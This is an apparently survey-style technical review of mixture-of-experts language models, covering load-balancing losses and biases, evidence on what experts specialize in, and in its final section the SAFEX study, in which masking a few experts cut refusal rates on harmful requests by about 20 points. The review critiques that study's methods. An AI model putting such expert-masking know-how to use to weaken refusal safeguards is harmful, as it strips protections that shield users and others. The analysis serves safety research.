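Biases can also be used for purposes other than balancing expert use. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) use them during fine-tuning to push experts that are less useful for the new task toward inactivity. They avoid the balancing loss because its gradients compete with those of the task. To preserve the information in the inactive experts, they run two other experts on every token, weighted by the router. After fine-tuning on a small mathematics dataset, OLMoE averaged 70.2 on seven arithmetic tests, compared with 65.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. The method changes several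 things at once, so this gain does not isolate the effect of the balancing loss.

### What the loss costs in prediction

In two sets of experiments, researchers trained matching language models with the loss and with the bias. They measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Imbalance in the table is the fraction by which the busiest expert's tokens exceed an even share, averaged over layers, so 0.72 means 72% more. The row for Ahrac and colleagues gives perplexity on web text. The experiments used different data, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

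| Experiment | Perplexity with loss | Perplexity with bias | Imbalance with loss | Imbalance with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Gao and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | 9.56 | 9.50 | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| The same, with softmax instead of sigmoid | 9.604 | 9.599 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Wang, Gao and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 7.97 | 7.92 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Ahrac and colleagues, 1 billion parameters | 20.54 | 20.40 | 0.53 | 0.08 |

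The bias gives a far more even load, but its advantage in perplexity is below 1% in every row and almost disappears with softmax. A stronger penalty would even out the load further but make predictions worse. Wang, Gao and colleagues varied α between 0 and 0.01 and found poor balance at the low end and clearly worse predictions at the high end.

Outside language-model pretraining, balancing can either raise or lower accuracy. *Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) compares routing methods for a small text classifier on five mixtures of tasks. Its figures imply that a Switch-style loss lowered average accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points relative to no balancing, while adding a load penalty to another routing method raised it by about 0.5 points. With five runs per method, neither difference is strong evidence about large models.

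The comparison by Wang, Gao and colleagues also changes both the balancing method and the amount of text over which balance is measured. They define the loss over a single sequence of text, whereas the bias responds to counts over a whole batch. The loss therefore favors even use of the experts within every sequence, which is a stricter requirement than even use across many sequences. Part of the apparent harm from the loss could come from that stricter requirement.

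### Small batches and the global batch

Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of this difference. In large training runs, each processor handles a micro-batch of only a few sequences, and the model updates its parameters after a global batch of hundreds. Most open-source training software computed the balancing loss within each micro-batch and then averaged the results. If a micro-batch contains only computer code, this loss pushes the router to spread code over all the experts.

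The remedy requires each processor to send only one number per expert in each layer, its token count. The processors average these counts to get fᵢ for the global batch, and each uses that value with its own Pᵢ. For fixed fᵢ the loss is linear in Pᵢ, so averaging the loss over processors gives exactly the loss for the global batch. If there are too few processors to hold the global batch at once, a buffer adds up the counts from successive micro-batches.

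The table compares models by how many sequences the loss counted tokens across. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems. Both are scored in percent.

| Total parameters, training tokens | Sequences | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion, 120 billion | 4 | 41.6 | 13.6 | 8.167 |
| | 512 | 43.5 | 15.3 | 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion, 400 billion | 4 | 49.0 | 21.3 | 7.347 |
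| | 512 | 49.8 | 25.4 | 7.198 |
| 15 billion, 400 billion | 16 | 60.0 | 48.1 | 5.778 |
| | 512 | 60.8 | 54.3 | 5.603 |
| 43 billion, 120 billion | 8 | 55.0 | 42.1 | 5.862 |
| | 128, with buffer | 57.3 | 46.3 | 5.779 |

Balancing over more sequences improved every measure at every size. A larger sample gives a less noisy estimate of fᵢ, so the gain might have come from the number of tokens rather than their variety. Qiu and colleagues tested this by drawing only as many random tokens from the global batch as a micro-batch holds and computing the loss from those. In the first setting this gave a perplexity of 8.041, close to the 8.038 of the full global batch, so variety explains almost all of the gain. Weakening the micro-batch loss did not achieve the same result, since dividing α by as much as eight never brought the perplexity below 8.154.

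The bias method depends on the batch in the same way. When Qiu and colleagues updated the biases from four sequences at a time, perplexity was 8.521, worse than with the loss. With 512 sequences it was 8.080, slightly worse than the 8.038 with the loss. These results show that the number of sequences counted matters more than the choice between loss and bias. The small gap at 512 sequences does not show that the loss is better, because the two versions also used different functions to turn scores into weights.

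Balancing over the global batch also let the experts differ more by subject. With micro-batch balancing, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics, and on English literature most experts had about the same frequency. With global balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Training that spreads every kind of text evenly across experts would make refusal less likely to depend on a few safety-critical experts, as some claim it does, but Qiu and colleagues did not study harmful requests.

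The early part of training matters most, apparently because many routing choices become fixed then. In 100,000-step runs, micro-batch balancing throughout gave a perplexity of 7.383, and global balancing throughout gave 7.199. Switching from micro-batch to global balancing after 10,000 steps achieved only a little over half of that improvement, with a perplexity of 7.283.

### Why the router learns to ignore shared directions

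Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer an explanation for the damage from small batches. Like Hernanz, they split each token's vector into a part μ that all tokens in the batch share and a remainder ξ, which averages to zero. They replace the standard loss with a simpler one, the squared distance between the experts' average probabilities and the even value 1/N. The argument then takes four steps:

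1. If the router scores are small, softmax is nearly linear, and expert *i*'s probability is about 1/N plus (zᵢ − z̄)/N, where z̄ is the token's average score over all experts.
2. Averaging over the tokens removes the ξ vectors. Expert *i*'s average probability is then about 1/N plus (wᵢ · μ − m)/N, where m is the average of wⱼ · μ over all experts.
3. The loss is therefore about (1/N²) · Σ (wᵢ · μ − m)².
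4. This is zero only if wᵢ · μ is the same for every expert.

The shared direction μ then adds the same amount to all the scores. Softmax and top-k routing depend only on differences between scores, so μ no longer affects which experts run.

Ignoring μ does little harm in a varied batch, because features that all tokens share can't help the router tell them apart. In a micro-batch of code, though, μ includes the features that mark the text as code, and the loss pushes the router to ignore them. The next micro-batch may be about law and have a different μ. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that these changes in what the router is pushed to ignore keep it from finding the informative directions.

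The proof covers only a router trained solely to balance expert use. In a real model, the main task opposes this effect, so the researchers expect the router to weaken shared directions rather than erase them. The result also explains why a bias interferes less. If μ gives some experts an advantage, lowering their biases can offset it without changing the router's own parameters.

To look for the effect, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran 16 sequences of web text through existing models. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, the tokens' vectors grew more alike in deeper layers, but after layer 11 the router's outputs did not. The router responded only weakly to the main direction the vectors shared. Trinity-Mini-Base, which uses biases instead of the loss, showed no sign of the router suppressing that direction. The same contrast appeared between DeepSeek-V2-Lite, trained with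 the loss, and Moonlight, which has the same architecture but was trained without it.

This fits the theory but does not isolate the effect of the loss, because the two models trained without it used Muon and the two trained with it used AdamW. In Trinity-Mini-Base, the vectors also did not become more similar with depth, so its router had less to suppress.

### What balancing does to the router's rows

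Ahrac and colleagues make a closer comparison, between two models with the same architecture, starting parameters, data and optimizer. Training on the main task moves a selected expert's router row and its input matrices along the same line, so both come to reflect the same tokens. A balancing loss weakens this alignment. It sends a gradient along each token's vector to every router row in the layer, so a row also changes in response to tokens its expert never processes.

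Ahrac and colleagues predicted that the rows would grow more alike. They measured the average cosine similarity between the rows, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Layer | With balancing loss | With bias only |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Middle | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| Last | 0.57 | 0.13 |

The rows were nearly three times as similar with the loss as without it. Ahrac and colleagues conclude that the loss breaks the coupling between routers and experts and leaves routers with less information for telling experts apart.

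That conclusion is too strong, because the model with the balancing loss also had a z-loss, which penalizes the square of log Σ exp(zⱼ) to keep router scores small for numerical stability. As long as that logarithm is positive, the z-loss gradient pushes every row in the same direction, against the token's vector, which makes the rows more alike. The balancing gradients have factors pⱼ · (fⱼ − Σ fᵢ pᵢ) that sum to zero over the experts, so under plain gradient descent they leave the average row unchanged. This no longer holds exactly with AdamW, which rescales the gradients, but much of the extra similarity may still come from the z-loss.

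Rows can also be similar without routing being poor. A component that all rows share adds the same amount to every score, so it does not change softmax routing, just as μ does not in the previous argument. OLMoE's developers used the same combination of balancing loss and z-loss, and the model still shows clear coupling. In all 16 layers, the experts that the router selected responded more strongly to a token than the others did, and the difference was larger than in DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Qwen3-30B-A3B.

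Ahrac and colleagues also built a router with no learned parameters to test how much of routing is summarizing past tokens. It keeps a running average of the vectors each expert has received and sends a new token to the experts whose averages it most resembles, with biases to keep expert use balanced. It had the lowest imbalance of all, 0.037, and its training perplexity was only 2.6% higher than the learned router's with biases. Most of what a router learns may be a summary of its experts' past inputs, although the learned router did better on rare tokens and tokens that fell between experts.

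### Busy processors and current practice

Balancing over the global batch protects the experts' training but allows uneven work within a step. In Qiu and colleagues' largest model, a step took 1.64 seconds with global-batch balancing and 1.55 seconds with micro-batch balancing, a slowdown of 5.8%. Exchanging the counts accounted for about one percentage point, and most of the rest came from processors waiting for busier ones. To even out the work within each step, they added a micro-batch loss with 1% of the global loss's weight. This cut the time to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

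Experts that share a processor can be unevenly busy as long as their combined work matches that of other processors. Molodtsov and colleagues therefore balance groups of experts and encourage differences within each group. Their router must take a fixed number of experts from every group, so it can't use every combination. Li notes that operators can also copy popular experts or move them between processors. This evens out the work without changing any routing decision, so it doesn't help train neglected experts.

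Current open-weight models mostly use the loss, the bias or both. Mixtral and OLMoE were trained with a Switch-style loss and a z-loss. Qwen3's developers computed the loss over the global batch. According to Li, they relied on this to let widely needed abilities form among the routed experts without a shared expert. DeepSeek-V3 adjusts its biases using counts over the whole batch and adds a loss that discourages extreme imbalance within a sequence. In experiments by Ahrac and colleagues, adding such a loss to the bias method raised perplexity on web text only from 20.40 to 20.44.

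Many of the safety experiments use Mixtral, OLMoE, Qwen3 or gpt-oss, all from model families trained with a balancing loss. The results may not carry over to models that balance expert use with biases instead, because training puts less pressure on their routers to treat all experts alike.

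## What do experts specialize in?

Balancing determines how many tokens each expert receives, but not which ones. Researchers have variously concluded that experts specialize in subjects, particular words, small linguistic operations, or nothing a person would recognize as a category. They disagree in large part because they measured different things. Some count how often the router selects an expert for a given kind of text. Others examine what an expert's neurons respond to or what its output adds to the prediction, and a few change an expert and measure how the model's answers change. These methods can give different results. A router might select an expert for every legal document even though the expert adds almost nothing to the predictions, and an expert that matters for legal documents might matter just as much for recipes.

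### The early disagreement

In 2024 Mixtral's developers counted how many of each expert's tokens came from each type of source, such as scientific papers or computer code. According to *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), the developers found little variation by topic and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely. *OpenMoE* (2024), a paper on another early open model, also reports little specialization by subject or programming language. The model's experts specialized more clearly by natural language and most strongly by individual token. Many tokens each went consistently to a few experts, whatever the surrounding text.

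*OLMoE* (2024) reached a different conclusion. It defined domain specialization as the share of a domain's tokens that the router sends to a given expert. Random routing would give a share of 12.5% in OLMoE and 25% in Mixtral. Many OLMoE experts were far from these levels on distinctive kinds of text, and one expert in the first layer processed nearly every token from scientific papers. On general web text, the experts were used much more evenly. Mixtral's experts stayed close to chance in every domain. The paper suggests that Mixtral's experts all began as copies of one dense network, which would have left them little room to diverge.

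They also measured vocabulary specialization, the share of a token's occurrences that go to one expert. This share was higher in later layers, where routing depended more on the token the model was about to predict than on the one it had just read. The most specialized expert they plotted scored about 90% and received many tokens such as Cyrillic and Devanagari letters.

A third measure, router saturation, is the share of experts selected by a partly trained model that the finished model also selects for the same token. After 1% of training, saturation had reached about 60% in the most settled layers, compared with the 12.5% expected from random routing. After 40%, it had reached about 80%. Much of the routing therefore takes shape very early, although the first layer settled much more slowly than the rest.

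Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. A few experts had high ratios for code or scientific papers, but most ratios were near or below 1. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the expert's selection rate on the source divided by its overall load, so it is OLMoE's measure on a different scale. For example, an expert with a 12.5% load that processes every token from scientific papers has a ratio of 8. The two distributions look similar, but OLMoE's developers emphasize the exceptional experts, while Lasy and colleagues emphasize the typical ones.

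Later experiments suggest that routing depends on context as well as the token. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday sentence and in a programming context. The two contexts activated mostly the same experts in the first layer but shared fewer in later layers. The researchers think OpenMoE showed a different pattern because its developers had not trained it for long enough.

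### Specialists in small tasks

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) measured how polysemantic the neurons inside experts are. A neuron here is one number in the intermediate vector that a feed-forward network computes, and it is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. They collected 5,000 tokens for each of 58 concepts, half with the concept and half without. They then picked the k neurons whose average activity differed most between the two halves and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If one neuron is enough to recognize the concept, the network has a neuron largely devoted to it.

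Each classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Across 12 models, the best single neuron in a mixture-of-experts model often scored close to 1. Dense models scored clearly lower with one neuron, and using more neurons only partly closed the gap. OLMoE, which has about 1 billion active parameters, also beat a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. Models that select a smaller share of their experts scored higher, and Mixtral scored lowest among the mixture-of-experts models.

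The comparison favors mixture-of-experts models in two ways. The researchers took the best layer of each dense model but the best expert from any layer of each mixture-of-experts model, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If the router spread tokens evenly, a Qwen3 expert would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, and only about 80 of those would be used for testing. The highest of thousands of scores from such small samples can be high partly by luck. Testing only on routed tokens can also upset the balance between tokens with and without the concept. If 90% of an expert's tokens have the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive gets an F1 of 0.95. Both effects grow as models have more experts and select fewer, so they could account for some of the trend with sparsity.

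Herbst and colleagues then described whole experts. For each one, they found the 20 passages where its weighted output was largest and had a language model write a one-sentence description. They then used the language model again to test the description on 10 passages where the expert was active and 10 where other experts were. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on this test. One expert completes chemical suffixes, another closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and a third responds to the names of Iranian provinces and districts. They conclude that experts are "fine-grained task experts" rather than specialists in subjects or words.

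To check whether the descriptions predict what experts do, Herbst and colleagues wrote new test sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. In "the elephant in the room", for example, an expert for idioms should run on the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. OLMoE selects only eight experts per token, so this shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router selected it 20% of the time, slightly more than the 12.5% expected by chance. The difference between the two sets of sentences is the evidence that the descriptions are predictive. They call the test causal, but they estimated each expert's contribution from its output and did not remove any expert to see whether the prediction changed.

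A further measurement supports their conclusion less than it seems to. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and used Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far the words each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer. In late layers the divergence was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as a sign that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. But splitting clusters into smaller ones never reduces this divergence and usually increases it. Separately computed clusters don't exactly subdivide each other, but almost any expert would still be expected to score higher with 5,000 clusters.

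### Collections of unrelated features

Lasy and colleagues asked what makes the router select an expert. They used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a token's vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, ideally stands for one concept. The dictionary for gpt-oss-20b had 131,072 features, about 128 of which were active on a typical token.

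These features predicted routing well. In a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, classifiers that used them to predict whether the router would select each expert reached an average F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.30 for classifiers that used the token's identity. No single feature was enough to predict routing well, since F1 in a later layer was 0.79 with all 128 active features and 0.28 with only the strongest one.

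They then took the 20 features that most favored each expert, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters of similar meaning. If an expert handled one subject, its features should fall into one cluster. Twenty features drawn at random from 50 equal clusters would fall into about 16.6 of them. The average per expert was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, roughly a third of the way from random to a single cluster. One expert responded both to C preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices.

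The experts' exact position on this scale depends on how the features are clustered. The algorithm might split what a chemist would consider one subject into several clusters, which would make a coherent expert look scattered. But random features fall into fewer clusters when the clusters are unequal in size, so the experts may be closer to random than the figures suggest. Even with both problems, an expert with features in 11 clusters probably covers more than one subject.

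Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why training might combine unrelated features. First, if two kinds of text rarely occur together, one expert can store computations for both with little interference. Second, balancing load within small batches spreads each subject over many experts. They did not train models to test either explanation.

They also described each expert using its 45 most important features. To compare this method with others, they had a language model judge from the description whether the expert was active in a passage.

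| Basis of the description | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Passages with the largest output (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Features that favor the expert | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Herbst and colleagues' method scores far below the 0.8 they reported, mostly because Lasy and colleagues' test is harder. Only 15% of its passages are positive, so always answering yes gives an F1 of 0.26, compared with 0.67 in the original test, which was evenly split. Lasy and colleagues also drew the positives from everything the router sent to an expert, whereas Herbst and colleagues used the moments when the expert was most active. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the older method's description was so narrow that it scored zero.

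The two accounts are therefore more compatible than they look. An expert's strongest outputs may all involve closing brackets even if most of the tokens it processes involve something else. A description based on peak activity would then cover only the brackets, while one based on routing would reflect the expert's overall work. Even the better descriptions have an F1 of about 0.5 or 0.6, which leaves much of the routing unexplained.

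### Routing follows the geometry of the vectors

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick think that the search for readable specialties starts in the wrong place. A router only multiplies a token's vector by a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. Let *a* and *b* be two tokens' vectors and *W* the router's matrix. They prove that

‖W(a − b)‖ ≤ ‖WΠ‖ · ‖Π(a − b)‖ + ‖W(I − Π)(a − b)‖

The left side is the distance between the two sets of router scores. Π is a projection that keeps only the part of a vector lying along the few directions in which the text's vectors are largest, and I − Π keeps the rest. The proof is short:

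1. The difference a − b is the sum of its part inside those directions and its part outside them.
2. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so the distance between the scores is at most the length of W times the inside part plus the length of W times the outside part.
3. ‖WΠ‖ is the greatest factor by which the router can stretch a vector that lies in the chosen directions. Multiplying it by the length of the inside part gives the first term.

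If the chosen directions contain most of the variation, the last term is small, and two tokens that are close in those directions must have similar scores. A simpler bound uses the greatest stretch in any direction, but it can be far too loose because the router may respond strongly to directions that are rare in real text.

Tokens with similar scores usually get the same experts. In the introduction's example, the scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the top two experts are selected. Expert 3 can replace expert 2 only if the gap of 0.5 between their scores closes. The smallest change that closes it has a length of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, so any token whose scores are within that distance of these gets the same two experts. But if the second and third scores are almost equal, a tiny change can swap the experts.

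Very different vectors can also produce the same scores. OLMoE's vectors have 2,048 dimensions and its routers have 64 rows, so a vector can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without affecting a layer's scores. In all five models that Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick tested, similar vectors had similar scores, while dissimilar vectors had similar scores in some cases and dissimilar scores in others. Their abstract describes similarity of vectors as both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but their proof and measurements support only the claim that it is sufficient.

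The bound holds for any linear router, including a random one. It shows that specialization comes from the vectors that earlier layers produce, but not that the resulting pattern can't be interpreted. Lasy and colleagues also start from the router's linearity, and reason that a dictionary of directions should therefore be a good tool for explaining it.

The case for unreadability rests on three experiments that count how often the router selects each expert. In the first, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took 60 language models' solutions to 30 problems from a mathematics competition and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections. They then measured the overlap between two solutions' sets as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either.

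When different writers solved the same problem, the sets of experts used to read their solutions overlapped by about 60%, which means that two sets of equal size would share three quarters of their experts. This was no more than the overlap between one writer's solutions to different problems. Two solutions to the same problem by one writer overlapped clearly more. Who wrote a solution therefore affects expert use about as much as which problem it solves. The same model read both texts in each comparison, so the 60% does not compare experts in different models. All the texts were competition mathematics, so the experiment does not show that mathematics and law use the same experts.

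The second experiment tracked which experts the model Ling-mini used on pairs of related prompts. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model read the prompts. Once it began to answer, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, with no sign in the prompts of which would happen.

In the third, gpt-oss-20b activated the same experts in its later layers when processing a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction error on such inputs by less than 10%, but raised it substantially on the model's answers. The researchers did not see a comparable collapse in a non-reasoning model, and suspect it happens because gpt-oss-20b begins every answer in much the same way. In such a model, routing recorded only on prompts can make experts wrongly appear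 interchangeable or unimportant.

### A core of experts used in every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that a small "standing committee" of experts receives most of the router's weight in every subject. They sorted the multiple-choice questions of MMLU into nine domains and averaged the router's weight on every expert for each domain. By default, they used only the weights at the last token of each question. To be a candidate for a layer's committee, an expert had to rank among the top k in at least eight of the nine domains. They then kept the candidates with the best combinations of high and stable rank.

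Committees had one to five members in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The committee with the largest share of the routing weight was in a late layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where four of 64 experts held 70.5%. In other layers, committees held as little as 14%. DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects six experts per token. If it always selected the same four among them and weighted all six equally, those four would hold 67% of the weight on the six.

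The committee results are compatible with the even loads that balancing produces, because those loads are averages over all tokens, while the committee results describe a single position, the end of a multiple-choice question. Questions in a fixed format tend to end alike whatever their subject, so their vectors at that position tend to be similar and to be routed similarly. A model can use the same few experts there in every domain and still use all its experts evenly over a long text.

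Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 samples of web text in ten languages and again found small committees, but with mostly different members. In the 14 layers with results for both datasets, the web-text committees have 28 members in total, and only eight of them also belong to the same layer's MMLU committee. Concentration at one position may be a general pattern, but the model does not use one fixed set of experts for every kind of text.

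They then masked the committee in one layer at a time and repeated the MMLU questions.

| Masked layer | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| Early | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| Middle | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| Late | 3% | 59% | 38% |

Masking these experts clearly harms the model, but the scores suggest general damage more than a loss of reasoning or knowledge. A model that had lost only the ability to work out or recall the answers would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. With the late layer masked, only 5% of the answers the model gave were correct. The researchers acknowledge that they did not mask random experts, or experts used equally often, for comparison, so the experiment can't show that committee members matter more than other experts.

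### Boosting one expert for mathematics

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, tested subject experts by intervening in the routing. They first estimated how strongly each token in a domain's questions influences the model's error and labeled the most influential 15% to 50% as domain-specific. They then scored each expert:

score = (how often the router selects the expert in the domain) × (share of its tokens that are domain-specific − share that are not)

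Finally, Do and colleagues tripled the router's weight on the top-scoring expert and gave ten models a sample of mathematics questions. All ten improved, by 3% to 45%. Boosting about 1% of the experts raised average accuracy across four subjects by 1.5 to 14.5 percentage points in four models. They conclude that every model they tested contains at least one expert for mathematics.

The score does not establish this, because it uses data from only one domain. An expert that processes the important tokens in every subject would score just as high for mathematics as a true mathematics expert. The improvements are real changes in behavior, but the main experiments do not compare them with the effect of boosting other experts. The largest improvement was in chemistry, where gpt-oss-120b rose from 50.2% to 79.2%. Fine-tuning raised it to 79.8%, and another method, which boosts experts associated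 with reasoning in general, raised it to 78.0%. Since three such different changes led to nearly the same score, they may all be fixing a general problem in how the model answers.

Results for gpt-oss-20b on biology support the same conclusion. The unmodified model scored 76.4%. Boosting the five or ten experts with the highest biology scores lowered accuracy to about 73%, while boosting the top 20 raised it to 78.7%. Multiplying the weights of those 20 by 0.1, which should weaken them, gave 77.0%, also slightly above the original. The main comparison uses the 78.7% result, the best from the settings tried. Do and colleagues have good evidence that changing the weights of a few experts can affect accuracy, but much weaker evidence that those experts specialize in the subject.

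### Changing single experts in a small model

*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports the most direct interventions, using a model whose experts are as simple as possible. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained the model with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 experts in each of its eight layers. Each expert reads one direction of the token's vector and writes along one direction. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and selects the experts with the highest cosine similarity to the token.

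Because each expert writes along a single direction, the researchers could list the words it makes more likely. After inspecting the experts, they judged about 15% to be clear specialists, for example in European capitals or in words such as "before" and "after". They found that 8% turned one kind of input into another kind of output, 12% mostly handled very common tokens, and 65% were moderately polysemantic. Most of these experts therefore lack a single clear meaning, even though each has one input and one output direction and the paper calls them "monosemantic by construction".

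Blocking an expert labeled as handling time words lowered the probability of those words by 34% on relevant prompts, and blocking one labeled as handling places lowered the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking the experts labeled as handling numbers and discourse words had almost no effect because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. A readable label therefore did not guarantee that the expert influenced the behavior described. Blocking randomly chosen experts also had no effect, but this is a weak control because the router selects at most 12 of the 1,024 experts at a time, so a random expert would almost never have run anyway. A fairer test would block another expert that the router had selected.

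Rewriting the place expert's output direction gives cleaner evidence because it leaves that layer's routing unchanged. This reduced the probability of place words by 46% on relevant prompts and did not change it on control prompts. Steering the router toward the expert for time words raised the probability of those words on 43 of 44 prompts, including unrelated ones such as the start of a recipe. Similar steering also worked in a version with an ordinary linear router. These experiments show that a single expert can have a specific causal role, but not how common such roles are in large models, where each expert is a whole feed-forward network with many input and output directions.

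### When is an expert "the" expert for a behavior?

Heavy use of an expert during a behavior is weak evidence that the expert is dedicated to that behavior. Suppose scientific papers make up 2% of a model's text, and the router sends every token from them to an expert that processes 12.5% of all tokens. By OLMoE's measure, that expert is 100% specialized in scientific papers, yet they make up only 16% of what it processes. The gap is wider for rarer behaviors. If one token in a thousand belongs to a harmful request, and the router sends all of them to one Qwen3-30B-A3B expert with an even share of the load, they account for 1.6% of that expert's tokens. Removing the expert would also affect how the model processes the other 98.4%.

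Lasy and colleagues make the same point about studies in which a few experts seem to control a language, a task or refusal. These studies show that an expert takes part in a behavior, but not that it does nothing else. An expert can also take part without being necessary, if other experts can replace it. Or it may be necessary only because the whole model fails without it, as the committee experiment may illustrate.

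Researchers can test whether one expert is responsible for refusal by removing it, since a label or a count of how often the router selects it is not enough evidence. Removing the expert should weaken refusal more than removing another expert that the router selects equally often on the same tokens. The effect should also appear in the model's answers to new requests, without general damage to the model. If several experts pass this test equally well, refusal depends on a group rather than on one expert.

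## Does switching off a few experts weaken a model's safety behavior?

*SAFEX*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper by researchers from Shenzhen University and ByteDance, found that masking a handful of experts lowered refusal rates by about 20 percentage points in each of four models. This is the main evidence that refusal depends on a few safety-critical experts, a dependence the researchers call "positional vulnerability". The masked experts clearly contribute to refusal, but it is less certain that they specialize in it, because the researchers did not report masking other experts that are used as often for comparison.

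### Choosing the experts

The researchers put together three sets of requests. The first contained plainly worded harmful requests on subjects such as fraud and illegal activity. The second contained disguised versions of the same requests, which a model is more likely to answer. The third contained harmless requests. They ran each set through a model and counted how often the router selected each expert, both while the model read the request and while it wrote its answer.

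A ranking from one sample depends partly on which requests are in it, so the researchers drew several samples from each set and kept only the experts that ranked near the top every time. This protects against chance results, but not against a difference that runs through a whole set. If disguised requests are usually longer than plain ones, every sample will contain that difference, and an expert that responds to length will pass the filter.

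They then divided the remaining experts into two groups. Experts that were often active on both plain and disguised harmful requests formed the detection group, which they think recognizes harmful content. Experts that were often active only on the plain requests formed the response-control group, which they think produces refusals. They reasoned that a disguised request keeps its harmful content but often gets an answer, so the experts that stop being active as often may be the ones that produce refusals.

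Neither definition uses the harmless requests. The detection group would therefore include any expert that is often active on all kinds of text, as many members of the "standing committees" that Wang, Xu and colleagues found across subjects would be. An expert that is often active on any plainly worded request, harmful or not, would be placed in the response-control group. This is a real possibility, since the *SAFEX* preprint reports that expert use was similar on harmless requests and plainly worded harmful ones.

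Another problem is that counting experts during the answer partly compares the wording of refusals with that of answers, because the models refused most of the plain requests and answered more of the disguised ones. An expert that helps write apologies would fall into the response-control group even if other parts of the model had already determined the refusal.

### Probing the detection group

To test the detection group, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using a single expert's output. Probes on the detection experts consistently scored higher on accuracy, precision, recall and F1 than probes on five experts chosen at random from nearby positions.

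A successful probe shows that an expert's output contains information about harm, but not that the model uses this information to refuse. The expert may not have detected the harm itself, since all the experts in a layer read from the same residual stream and can pass on what attention or earlier layers computed.

The probes may also have learned to recognize a request's topic. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) tested six concepts, including religion, in Qwen3-30B-A3B and found that each had its own path through the experts. If the harmful requests are more often about fraud and the harmless ones about cooking, the two sets will use different experts regardless of how the model processes the user's intent. Separating topic from intent requires harmful and harmless requests on the same topics. The problem is smaller for the response-control group, because every disguised request has a plain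 counterpart on the same topic.

### Masking the response-control group

The researchers then masked the response-control experts and measured how often each model refused harmful requests. Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-MoE-16B are older, smaller models.

| Model | Experts masked | Share of routed experts | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 0.20% | 93.6% | 71.6% | 22.0 |
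| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 0.35% | 87.4% | 65.0% | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 0.29% | 85.2% | 64.4% | 20.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 0.78% | 70.8% | 51.2% | 19.6 |

The "22%" in the paper's abstract is a fall of 22 percentage points, or about 24% of Qwen3's original refusal rate. All four models kept roughly three quarters of their original rate. If refusal depended only on the masked experts, masking them should have removed most of it. The results fit better with refusal depending on many parts of the model, with a few experts contributing disproportionately.

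The share of experts masked understates how much the masking changed, because the researchers chose experts that process more tokens than average. In Qwen3, 384 experts process each token. Twelve experts with average loads would account for fewer than one of those 384 on average, while twelve that each processed half of all tokens would account for six. Masking those twelve would also bring in an average of six replacements per token.

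### Missing controls

The *SAFEX* preprint and conference slides don't report masking random experts or other experts that are used equally often. They use random experts only as a baseline for the probes.

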